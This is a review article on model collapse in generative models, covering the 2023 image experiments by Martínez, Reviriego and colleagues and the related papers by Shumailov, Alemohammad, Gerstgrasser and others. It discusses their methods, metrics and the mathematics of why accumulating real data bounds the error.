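# Pedro Reviriego and the model-collapse debate: the 2023 experiments, the rival papers and the critiques

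## The two 2023 experiments by Martínez, Reviriego and colleagues

Model collapse is the worsening of generative AI models, which produce images or text, when each new version trains on the output of earlier versions. Researchers call this output synthetic data, and they call what people made or recorded real data. They differ on how severe the decline must be to count as collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use the term for any loss of performance that comes with growing use of synthetic data over time. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, require error that keeps getting notably worse from one round to the next, and they don't count a chain of models whose error stays within a bound.

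Experiments in two 2023 papers produced the effect with small image generators. Pedro Reviriego, one of the six authors, is a professor at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. He spent years on Ethernet hardware and error-correcting codes before moving into AI in 2019, according to his CV (Reviriego, 2025). His co-authors are Gonzalo Martínez, first author of both papers, and José Alberto Hernández, both at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, and Lauren Watson, Marc Juarez and Rik Sarkar at the University of Edinburgh.

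In early 2023, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues asked in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet* what happens to image generators trained on a web partly filled with the output of earlier generators. In June they returned to the question in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet* (2023), with more images and with measurements. Other researchers still cite both papers, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists them among the empirical observations of model collapse.

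Developers train image generators on pictures that crawlers collect from the web, users post the generators' output back to the web, and the next crawl collects that output too. Early generators, for example, drew hands badly. Martínez and colleagues wondered whether a newer model that could draw hands well would learn to draw bad ones from its predecessors' pictures, and whether such faults would build up over several rounds of training or stop at some point. They doubted that developers could simply detect the synthetic pictures and remove them.

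The web has since moved a long way in that direction. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 through a detector and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. The share was over a third among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These figures cover only text, and the detector sometimes misjudges individual pages, but anyone who crawls recent webpages in 2026 will collect a lot of synthetic data.

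### Diffusion models and two ways to feed them

Both papers use diffusion models, the type of image generator behind tools such as DALL-E 2. The first paper took its model from a coding tutorial, and the tutorial's author, Béres (2022), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gives a plain account of how it works. During training, the program takes an image, mixes random noise into it, and trains a neural network to separate the two again. The mixture is

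noisy image = s × image + n × noise, with s² + n² = 1,

and the program draws a new noise level each time, from a faint haze to almost nothing but static. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network splits this into a guess at an image and a guess at the noise, the program mixes the two back together with slightly less noise than before, and the cycle repeats until a picture is left. The network has nothing to go on except its training images. If a good part of them have smeared petals, it learns to produce smeared petals.

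A generation consists of training a model and then sampling a set of new images from it. The experimenter chooses what the next model trains on, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) sets out the two main options in symbols. Let Gⱼ be the images from the j-th model and Dₙ the training set of the n-th. Under replacement, Dₙ = Gₙ₋₁, so each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, Dₙ = D_real ∪ G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ₋₁, so each model trains on the real images and all the synthetic images generated so far. The first paper used accumulation, and the second used replacement.

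### The first paper: flowers, with the real photographs kept

Martínez and colleagues trained the tutorial's model on 1,023 photographs from the Oxford Flowers collection, about ten for each of its 102 categories. They trained it for 40 epochs, or nominal passes through the training set. They then used this model to generate synthetic flower images, added them to the photographs and trained a second model on the mixture. They repeated the process until they had four models.

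They varied α, the number of images added from the newest model divided by the size of the training set before the addition. With α = 1 the set doubles at every step, with α = 0.5 it grows by half, and with α = 2 it triples. The number of real photographs never changes, so their share of the set is multiplied by 1/(1 + α) at each step. For the n-th model the real share is (1/(1 + α))ⁿ⁻¹, or (1/(1 + α))³ for the fourth.

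| Real share of the training set | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second model | 66.7% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Third model | 44.4% | 25% | 11.1% |
| Fourth model | 29.6% | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| Images in the fourth model's set | about 3,450 | 8,184 | 27,621 |

The share of real data fell faster than it would have if each generation had added a fixed batch as large as the original set. In that case, the share would have been 1/n for the n-th model, or 25% for the fourth. Every training set still contained all 1,023 photographs, which is why the first paper matters to the later dispute over whether keeping the real data prevents collapse.

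The generated flowers got worse at all three values of α, and the damage grew with the share of synthetic images. With α = 1, quality fell quickly at each step, and Martínez, Reviriego and colleagues judged that the fourth model could not produce a single flower of sufficient quality. With α = 0.5, the decline was much milder, though the fourth model's flowers were still far worse than the first's. With α = 2, the decline was more severe than with α = 1.

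The result at α = 1 is worse than dilution alone would explain. If a model faithfully reproduced its training mixture, about one in eight of its images would resemble the real photographs and should look like flowers. If none did, the models were adding new errors at each generation as well as copying old ones.

Too little training could have caused the degeneration, since Béres recommends at least 50 epochs for good results and the group had used 40. Martínez and colleagues therefore repeated the α = 1 run with 80 epochs. The flowers still degenerated, and after a few generations the model was producing noise. This makes too little training a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out. The tutorial trains on about 6,500 images, so each of its epochs updates the network several times as often as an epoch on 1,023 images. If the group left the tutorial's other settings alone, then even at 80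 epochs their first model got only about a quarter of the training that Béres recommends. Any resulting faults in its flowers remained in the training set of every later model.

The paper lacks two useful controls. The fourth model at α = 1 trained on 8,184 images, seven-eighths of them synthetic. Comparing it with a model trained in the same way on 8,184 real photographs would show how much harm the synthetic images did, and the full Oxford collection, with 8,189 images, is large enough for this. The paper also has no run in which the original 1,023 photographs alone get the same amount of training as the growing mixtures did, which would show whether adding synthetic images was worse than adding nothing.

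The paper also reports no metrics, although the tutorial's code includes a quality score. The group presented only panels of sample flowers and described what they saw in them. They mention no repeated runs, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference between the three settings is due to chance. The three settings came out in the expected order, which is some evidence that α matters but doesn't show how much.

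Martínez and colleagues called the paper a work in progress and its results preliminary, and listed the small dataset and simple model as limitations. They wanted to try larger datasets and to combine the output of several different generators in one training set, but wrote that some of these experiments need more computing power than most university groups have.

### The second paper: nine generations of replacement

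The June paper, which Springer published in 2024 in its Lecture Notes in Computer Science series, uses larger datasets and includes measurements missing from the first paper. Martínez and colleagues also changed the design so that, for nine generations, each model trained only on its predecessor's images, in a set the same size as the original. They called this a worst case and said it isn't realistic, because the web will continue to contain human work and the output of many different tools. They chose it to amplify the effect and keep the computing manageable, and they left growing datasets for future work. As a result, the new measurements cover only the case in which the real images are gone. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, their first paper had been the first to study this loop over generations.

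The first set of runs used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, each a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels. Here the generator takes the wanted digit as an input, and the group varied a setting called guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the version they used. At each step the network makes two estimates of the noise in the picture z, one with the label c (say, "seven") and one without it, and the program combines them:

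ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z).

With w = 0 the second term vanishes and the program simply draws a seven. As w rises, each step moves the picture away from what digits generally look like and towards whatever is most distinctive of sevens. Individual images get better but less varied. Ho and Salimans use three neighbouring clusters of points to illustrate the closely related method that inspired theirs. As the guidance gets stronger, the samples for each cluster crowd into a smaller region, further from the other two. Guidance is therefore a form of sampling bias that favours typical, high-quality output.

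The group tried w at 1.0 (strong guidance), 0.1 (weak) and 1e-10 (effectively none). To measure fidelity, meaning how closely the generated digits resemble real ones, they trained a classifier on the original MNIST images and had it label the generated ones. The classifier's accuracy falls if a generated "three" no longer looks like a three. They also recorded cross-entropy, which rises when the classifier spreads its confidence over several digits.

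With strong guidance, accuracy stayed close to 100% through all the generations and cross-entropy remained very low. With weak guidance, accuracy fell and cross-entropy rose. Without guidance, accuracy fell much faster, and some images no longer looked like any digit. Simple digits such as 1 degraded less than more complicated digits such as 3 and 9.

Strong guidance probably isn't a cure, despite these numbers, because a classifier would give a perfect score to 60,000 copies of the same clear seven. Martínez and colleagues noticed that the strongly guided digits tended to look alike, which suggested to them that diversity had shrunk, while the weakly guided digits seemed to keep their variety. They judged this by looking at samples. The usual metrics don't work on images as small as MNIST's, and they reported that they had found no efficient way to measure diversity with the classifier.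 They therefore had no measurement to support the more interesting half of the MNIST result, that guidance preserves fidelity by reducing variety. It is still plausible, since each model learns from samples that guidance has already made more alike, and guidance then reduces the variety of its output further.

They ran the second set of experiments without guidance on colour photographs, using all 8,189 images in the Oxford Flowers collection and 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of birds. At this size, the standard metrics work. They use Inception, an image-recognition neural network, to turn each image into a list of numbers describing its features. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) treats each list as a point and measures how far apart the real and generated images are in their average and spread, so a lower score is better.

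Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that FID combines two problems in one number. A generator can score badly because its images look wrong or because they cover only part of the range of real images. Precision and recall measure these problems separately. Precision is the percentage of generated images that fall inside the region of feature space that the real images occupy, so it measures fidelity. Recall is the percentage of real images that fall inside the region that the generated images occupy, so it measures diversity. Martínez and colleagues also computed density and coverage, variants of precision and recall that are less sensitive to a few stray images.

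Every metric got worse. For the flowers, FID rose almost linearly with each generation. For the birds, it rose faster in the early generations, and the authors thought this might be because the bird dataset is more complex. Precision, density, recall and coverage all fell to zero. The images first lost detail, and after a few generations they were unrecognisable as flowers or birds. Eventually the models produced only noise, and every later generation did the same.

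In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple tests with known right answers on the common fidelity and diversity metrics. All of the metrics, including precision, recall, density and coverage, failed many of the tests. That is a reason not to read much into the exact shape of the curves or the gap between flowers and birds. It hardly affects the main finding, because the images' decay into noise is visible without a metric. The zero recall doesn't show whether the models first narrowed to a few kinds of flower, since images that have turned to noise don't overlap with real photographs and would bring recall to zero either way.

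It's also hard to say why the photographs ended in noise when the digits didn't. The MNIST runs differed only in guidance, which isolates its effect, and the unguided runs produced malformed digits. The photograph runs were also unguided, but they used a different sampling method and much more complex images. They also had far fewer examples per category, with about 80 photographs for each kind of flower and 59 for each kind of bird, compared with some 6,000 images for each digit. Martínez, Reviriego and colleagues suspected the complexity of the images. The shortage of examples seems at least as likely, and no run in the paper separates the two.

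## How the Shumailov and Alemohammad papers compare, 2023 to 2024

Martínez, Reviriego and colleagues posted their first paper in February 2023. In May, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) reported a similar decline in language models and simple statistical models in *The Curse of Recursion*, and named it model collapse. They explained on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that they had dropped their original title, *Model Dementia*, after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected, and had picked the new one from five suggested by Google's chatbot Bard. Martínez's group posted its second paper in June. In July, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), most of them at Rice University, posted the preprint of *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. In July 2024, *Nature* published a revised version of the May paper as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively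 generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024).

### Why repeated sampling loses rare events

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one model pollute the training set of the next, which then learns a distorted picture of reality. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning the rare cases. In late collapse, its distribution hardly resembles the original and often has much less variety. This definition is broader than Gerstgrasser and colleagues' because a model that has lost some rare words already counts as collapsing.

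The *Nature* article lists three sources of error. Statistical approximation error comes from drawing a finite number of samples. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the true distribution however much data it gets, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from a bias in the optimisation method.

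In the 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues listed only two sources of error, sampling and a single functional error. They called sampling the primary source because without it, collapse would stop after one generation. For example, a bell curve fitted to data with two humps is wrong, but fitting another bell curve to unlimited samples from the first adds no further error. The training-procedure error added in 2024 weakens this argument, since a biased procedure could push every generation a little further off even with unlimited data.

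Sampling alone is still enough to eliminate rare events. If a word has probability q and each generation's dataset consists of M independently drawn words, the chance that the next dataset doesn't contain the word is (1 − q)^M. For a word expected to appear once, with q = 1/M, that chance is about 37%. A model that copies the frequencies in its training set then gives the missing word a probability of zero, so the word can't reappear in later generations.

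A word that survives the first round can still disappear later. Its frequency moves up and down with no tendency in either direction until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays, so in the long run only one word is left. Because the average frequency over many runs has to remain q, a given word ends at 1 with probability q and disappears with probability 1 − q.

The Gaussian theorem in the *Nature* article gives a similar result for continuous data. Compute the mean and variance of M data points, draw M new points from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution goes to infinity. (They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the mass of one distribution to turn it into the other.)

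The variance shrinks because each refit multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and long products of such factors almost always shrink. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. The mean also takes a random step at each generation. If the original variance is σ², the expected squared error of the mean grows by σ²/M each time. It grows without limit because of a few rare runs in which the variance becomes enormous. In nearly every run, the curve narrows to a spike and stops moving at some finite distance from where it began. The theorem therefore predicts that practically every run will lose variety, but not that a typical run will drift arbitrarily far.

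*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples narrows to nothing after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each. The time until a word disappears grows about linearly with the number of times it occurred in the original text. With 60,000 samples per generation, the size of the MNIST digit collection, a simple bell curve would last for tens of thousands of generations, whereas the image models degraded in about ten or fewer. The comparison is loose because images are far more complicated than bell curves, but it suggests that flaws in the networks and their training caused most of the degradation in the image experiments.

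*Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how such flaws build up in diffusion models. In each generation, the network is trained to match the current training mixture instead of the real distribution. It also learns that mixture imperfectly, and its error passes through the denoising steps into the next set of images.

In their general set-up, Shumailov and colleagues let each training set combine the newest model's output, the previous generation's data and the original data in proportions α, β and γ. Their theorem covers only replacement, where β = γ = 0 and each training set consists entirely of the newest model's output. The article gave this condition as α = γ = 0 until Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues issued an *Author Correction* in March 2025.

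In the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues also simulated fitting a bell curve to all the data from every generation so far. The errors were much smaller, and the estimates became steadier as the pool of data grew. They concluded that the changes were weaker but still inevitable. Critics in 2024 reached a different conclusion from the same kind of set-up.

### The language-model test

Shumailov and colleagues ran one experiment on images, using a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it on MNIST, replacing the training data with the model's output at each generation, and by generation 20 the images looked like a blend of all the digits. The *Nature* article reports this only in its supplement and concentrates on language.

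The language experiment used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which means they continued training an already trained model, to avoid the energy use of training from scratch. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

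Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any of the original text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. That is a serious loss, but the model was still far better at the task than before fine-tuning.

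In the other version, each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data, and Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation. They also trained for ten epochs in this version and five in the version without real data, so the real data may not explain all of the difference. Still, the result fits poorly with the paper's 2023 abstract, where they wrote that the use of generated content causes irreversible defects. In 2024 they narrowed this to its "indiscriminate" use, which fits their experiment better.

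Later generations of the model produced more sequences that the original model would have given a high probability, and also more that it would practically never have produced. After a prompt about medieval church-building, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Some of this may come from how the group generated the text. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it is a form of sampling bias. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, had already compared beam search with a method close to random drawing over 13 rounds of retraining the language model GPT-2, counting quotation marks as a crude sign of repetitive text. The average count per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with near-random drawing and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

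Shumailov and colleagues also noticed many repeated phrases in their data. When they reran the experiment with a penalty on repetition, perplexity doubled from the original run, so repetition is unlikely to have been the whole cause. The rerun doesn't show how the models would have performed with random sampling instead of beam search, which is the comparison needed to test whether beam search contributed.

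### Three loops and sampling bias

Alemohammad and colleagues worked with images and trained each model from scratch. They called the decline Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease. They counted a chain of models as MAD if the expected distance between generated and real data grows over the generations, so a chain whose error levels off doesn't qualify. They distinguished three loops by what happens to the real data.

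| Loop | Training data after the first generation | What Alemohammad and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only earlier models' output | Fidelity or diversity falls |
| Synthetic augmentation | The original real data plus synthetic data | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | New real data each time plus synthetic data | Error settles at a level that depends on the mix |

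The first Martínez–Reviriego paper used synthetic augmentation, and the second used a fully synthetic loop. Alemohammad and colleagues varied sampling bias in each loop with a parameter λ, where λ = 1 means no bias and lower values favour typical output. For diffusion models, λ = 1/(1 + w), where w is the guidance strength.

The largest experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues used StyleGAN2, an image generator that learns by competing against a second network trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. They trained it on 70,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. In the fully synthetic loop without sampling bias, a cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger with each generation. FID rose, and both precision (fidelity) and recall (diversity) fell. With sampling bias (λ = 0.7), precision improved, but recall fell even faster and FID still rose.

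They then kept all 70,000 photographs and added 70,000 synthetic faces from every earlier model, so that by the sixth generation one image in six was real. The same pattern appeared more weakly, and the metrics worsened more slowly. This supports the first Martínez–Reviriego paper with nearly seventy times as many real images, a different kind of model and actual measurements. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data only delay an inevitable decline. Six generations of StyleGAN2 are too few to establish that, because metrics that worsen over six generations may still level off later.

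Alemohammad and colleagues used MNIST again for the fresh data loop. They trained one initial model on 2,000 real digits and another on 3,000, then trained every later generation on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones. Within a few generations, FID reached the same level from both starting points. That level depended on the mix of data rather than the quality of the first model.

Alemohammad and colleagues used simulated Gaussian data in 100 dimensions to test when synthetic data help in a training loop that includes fresh real data. For each mix of real and synthetic data, they calculated how many real samples a model trained only on real data would need to do equally well. The synthetic data helped if that number was higher than the number of fresh real samples in the mix. With sampling bias, synthetic data helped up to a threshold and did harm beyond it, and stronger bias lowered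 the threshold. The tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data also shrank as the amount of real data grew. Without sampling bias, synthetic data always helped. They left open whether this holds beyond Gaussian models, and they doubted that anyone samples without bias in practice.

The MNIST runs by Alemohammad and colleagues in the fully synthetic loop nearly repeat the guidance experiment in the second Martínez–Reviriego paper. Both groups trained diffusion models on the 60,000 digits and used the same type of guidance. The strong setting in the Martínez experiment, w = 1, corresponds to λ = 0.5, which Alemohammad and colleagues also tested. The groups agree on fidelity, finding that the digits stay legible only with guidance.

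Martínez and colleagues could judge diversity only by looking at samples. Alemohammad and colleagues measured recall by replacing Inception with LeNet, a small network for recognising digits. Recall fell faster with guidance than without. At λ = 0.8, recall was at zero by the tenth generation, and the output had shrunk to about one version of each digit. These measurements bear out what Martínez and colleagues had suspected.

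The results for weak guidance are less clear. Martínez and colleagues saw no loss of variety at w = 0.1, which corresponds to λ = 0.91, while Alemohammad and colleagues measured falling recall even without guidance (λ = 1). But recall also falls when digits become illegible, as the unguided ones had by generation ten, so the drop doesn't prove that Martínez and colleagues' visual impression was wrong.

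### Who studied the loop first

Martínez and colleagues claimed to have been first to study the feedback loop, and wrote in their second paper that the Shumailov paper had "followed our initial steps". They credited one earlier work as their inspiration, *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* by Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022). Hataya and colleagues had replaced 20%, 40% or 80% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled images, with images made by the generator Stable Diffusion. A common image classifier scored 75.7% when trained on the real photographs, 74.5% with 20% replaced and 65.3% with 80% replaced.

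Hataya and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on each mixture. At 80% synthetic images, precision rose from 0.67 to 0.80 and recall fell from 0.64 to 0.49. A single round was enough to produce the gain in fidelity and loss of diversity that later appeared in the guidance experiments. Hataya and colleagues stopped after that round and so didn't study a loop, a distinction Martínez and colleagues were right to draw.

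*Data Feedback Loops*, from September 2022, is a more serious problem for the claim. Taori and Hashimoto started from human-made data. At each round, they added m new human-made examples and k examples from the latest model, then retrained on everything accumulated so far. They tracked biases, such as how often a model labels the people in pictures as women. They proved that if a single training run shifts the bias by at most δ, the total shift stays below δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds follow. If four-fifths of the new examples come from the model, this bound is 5δ.

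The bound is of little use when δ is large. In one experiment, about 70% of the people in a set of pictures of activities were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto also used this procedure in the GPT-2 experiment, which retrained a generative model on its own output for 13 rounds about five months before the first Martínez–Reviriego paper.

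The second paper's statement is wrong as a claim about feedback loops in general. But the sentence also mentions degeneration in diffusion models, and neither of the 2022 papers contradicts that narrower claim. Taori and Hashimoto measured bias in models that labeled real pictures or completed real prompts, while Martínez and colleagues had their models generate whole images and showed that the images decayed.

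Alemohammad and colleagues also claimed to be the first, in their case with the fresh data loop. *Data Feedback Loops* weakens this claim too, because its procedure adds new human data at every round.

Shumailov and colleagues released *The Curse of Recursion* after the first Martínez–Reviriego paper appeared, but the dates can't show whether one group influenced the other. The 31 May 2023 version of *The Curse of Recursion* doesn't cite that paper, Hataya and colleagues, or *Data Feedback Loops*. The second Martínez–Reviriego paper did not yet exist. On Light Blue Touchpaper, the group did acknowledge one predecessor, the writer Ted Chiang, whom they had noticed only after publishing. Chiang had remarked in February 2023 that copies of copies get worse.

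The main reference list of the *Nature* article, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, has 22 entries, but it omits both Martínez–Reviriego papers, both of the 2022 papers and the work by Alemohammad and colleagues. By July 2024, all of these had been public for about a year or longer. The related-work section in the article's supplement presents catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples, as the topics closest to model collapse. Readers who know the subject only from *Nature* would not learn that others had already run loops in which models train on generated data.

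Alemohammad and colleagues cite both Martínez–Reviriego papers. They describe the first as offering only qualitative evidence on a small dataset, which is fair. They say the second found that sampling bias could prevent the loss of image quality "in small datasets". That is a strange description of MNIST, which they used themselves, and it omits the second paper's remark that strongly guided digits looked alike. They also describe the Shumailov experiments as free of sampling bias, which overlooks the beam search.

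Later papers draw on all three groups for different things. Martínez and colleagues ran early experiments with image generators. Shumailov and colleagues explained mathematically how sampling destroys variety and tested the effect on a language model. Alemohammad and colleagues classified the loops and measured how much guidance reduces diversity. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who in 2024 challenged the conclusion that collapse is inevitable, cite both Martínez–Reviriego papers and *Data Feedback Loops*.

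## Whether keeping the real data prevents collapse, 2024 to 2026

In most of the early experiments, researchers threw away the real data after the first generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that on the web, old pages stay online when new synthetic ones appear. They compared replacing old data with accumulating it, using text, molecules and faces. When they accumulated data, each generation added one synthetic batch as large as the original dataset, so 1/n of the n-th model's training data was real.

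For text, they trained language models with 9 to 126 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories at kindergarten reading level written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data were therefore synthetic, so the experiment measures drift from those stories rather than from human writing. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size for the next generation. The smallest model's loss on held-out stories (the logarithm of perplexity) was 1.82 in the first generation. By the fourth, it rose to 2.39 under replacement but fell to 1.74 under accumulation. When the models favoured likely words more strongly, a form of sampling bias, the loss reached 5.82 under replacement but stayed at 1.75 under accumulation.

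Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the difference. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data with a wholly synthetic set that grew as fast as the accumulated one, and the fourth model's loss was 2.18. The larger dataset therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between replacement and accumulation, and keeping the older data accounts for the rest.

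The drop from 1.82 to 1.74 doesn't mean that the synthetic stories were as good as real ones. In a run on a fifth of TinyStories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 for the first model to 2.28 by the fourth generation, but training the first model for three passes over the same original stories lowered it to 1.99. These models were undertrained at first, so almost any further training helped.

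The molecule experiment used 40,000 examples and a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight generations, test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it jumped with the first model trained on synthetic data and rose little after that.

The results for faces were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs. Under replacement, the models ended up producing a single face. Under accumulation, the error kept rising, but much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, while glasses and accessories became rare. The models could still reproduce glasses and hats when reconstructing a photograph, but seldom included them in new faces. In their discussion, the group wrote that collapse "no longer occurs"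 with accumulation, which is too strong for this experiment.

### Why the error stays bounded in linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression. Each data point has d input numbers x and an output y = x·w* + noise, where the noise has variance σ². A model estimates the unknown weights w* from T such points by least squares. To produce synthetic data, it takes the same inputs, computes outputs from its estimate and adds fresh noise.

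Fitting one batch from the previous model gives back that model's weights plus a new random error eₙ. For independent inputs with unit variance, the expected squared size of eₙ is

c = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

Under replacement, ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Because the errors are independent, their expected squares add up, so the n-th model has an expected squared error of c·n.

Under accumulation, the n-th model fits n equal batches, and its estimate is the average of the separate fits. The first n − 1 batches average to ŵₙ₋₁, and the newest gives ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Therefore ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n, and the expected squared error is

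c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c·π²/6 ≈ 1.64c.

With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, c is 0.1. The tenth model's error is 1.0 under replacement and 0.155 under accumulation. If the data set grows but is wholly synthetic, as in the TinyStories control, the error is c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). This is 0.29 for the tenth model and grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

The proof covers only random sampling error, because the linear model can represent the truth exactly and least squares always finds the best fit. Real networks also make errors because of their limited expressiveness and imperfect training, the other two sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues listed.

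### The flowers that degraded anyway

One earlier result didn't fit, because the flowers in the first Martínez–Reviriego paper decayed even though every training set kept all 1,023 photographs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues called this "slightly contradictory evidence", noted the different model and much smaller dataset, and left the discrepancy for future work. In an appendix, they wrote that collapse seemed to occur only when each step added twice as many images as the set already held (α = 2). They misread the result, since Martínez and colleagues also saw the flowers decay at α = 1 and α = 0.5.

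The two groups also added data at different rates. In the flower experiments, the share of real data fell faster at α = 1 than under the 1/n rule used for TinyStories. But at α = 0.5, the fourth flower model had a larger share of real data than the fourth TinyStories model, and the flower images still got worse.

Neither paper works out the linear model for the flower schedule, but the same averaging argument applies. The newest batch makes up α/(1 + α) of the training set, and the batches keep growing, so each new random error is smaller than the last. The n-th model adds cα/(1 + α)ⁿ to the squared error, and the total approaches c(2 + α)/(1 + α). At α = 1 the limit is 1.5c, slightly lower than under the 1/n rule, so the shrinking share of real data cannot alone explain the flower results.

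The calculation changes if every network also makes the same mistake, such as smearing fine petals. Suppose each one adds a fixed error b to the error already in its training set. At constant α, the average error in the training set rises by bα/(1 + α) per generation, so it grows linearly. Under the 1/n rule it rises by b/n, so it grows logarithmically.

| Schedule | Real share, fourth model | Random error (squared), fourth model | Limit of random error | Repeated error, fourth model |
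|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0% | 4c | none | 4b |
| 1/n rule | 25% | 1.42c | 1.64c | 2.08b |
| α = 0.5 | 29.6% | 1.47c | 1.67c | 2b |
| α = 1 | 12.5% | 1.44c | 1.5c | 2.5b |
| α = 2 | 3.7% | 1.32c | 1.33c | 3b |

Random error shrinks as α rises, but the flower images got worse. Repeated error would produce the observed order, but so would almost any explanation in which synthetic images do harm. Repeated error is also nearly the same under the 1/n rule as at α = 0.5, so if it is the cause, the flower experiment must have differed from TinyStories mainly in the size of b, not in the schedule.

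A simple network trained on about ten photographs per category could plausibly have a large b. The autoencoders' slow worsening under accumulation would fit a smaller one. Both explanations are untested, because none of the experiments measured b or varied only the number of flower photographs. Running the flower model with accumulation on the full Oxford collection would be an easy first test.

### Training on a fixed budget

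A practical problem with full accumulation is that the training set grows forever. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a compromise that keeps all the data in the pool but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. They tried it in five settings, including bell curves, linear regression and small language models. Test loss rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

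They also returned to the bell curve that Shumailov and colleagues had refitted until its variance vanished. When all earlier data are kept and each generation adds m new points, the expected variance approaches the original variance times sin(π/√m)/(π/√m), which is 84% of the original for m = 10 and 98% for m = 100. Some change is inevitable, as Shumailov and colleagues had concluded, but it is small and has a limit.

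Kazdan and colleagues then asked whether the number of real examples or their share of the data matters more. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on different mixtures of real and synthetic answers, and found that both mattered. Adding a modest amount of synthetic data lowered the loss when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but with more real examples, synthetic data almost always raised it. The threshold probably depends on the model and task, so it can't be applied to 1,023 flower photographs. But the result shows that synthetic data can make a model worse without a runaway decline over generations.

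### Bounded error can still mean wasted data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also studied linear regression, and concluded that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse. They looked at a single round of training on n points, of which a share p is synthetic. Let q² measure how far the synthetic data's underlying rule is from the real one. When n is much larger than d, the test error is approximately

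σ²d/n + p²q².

More data shrink the first term but not the second. Unless p goes to zero, the error stops falling at a floor of p²q². Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and give 1% synthetic data as an example of a share that can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review, puts the figure at 0.1%. Any fixed share creates a floor, so neither number is a threshold.

However, the floor can be very low. With p = 1%, it is q²/10,000. If σ² and q² are both 1, the floor is as large as the ordinary error only once there are 10,000 data points per input dimension. Such a floor matters to a developer who expects steady gains from more data, but it is a much less severe problem than generators that produce noise.

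The experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues support a weaker claim than the theorem. When they trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed the improvement from adding training data. They expected performance to plateau eventually. They also found that larger models often suffered more from synthetic data, although their theory predicts the reverse for models that are very large relative to the dataset.

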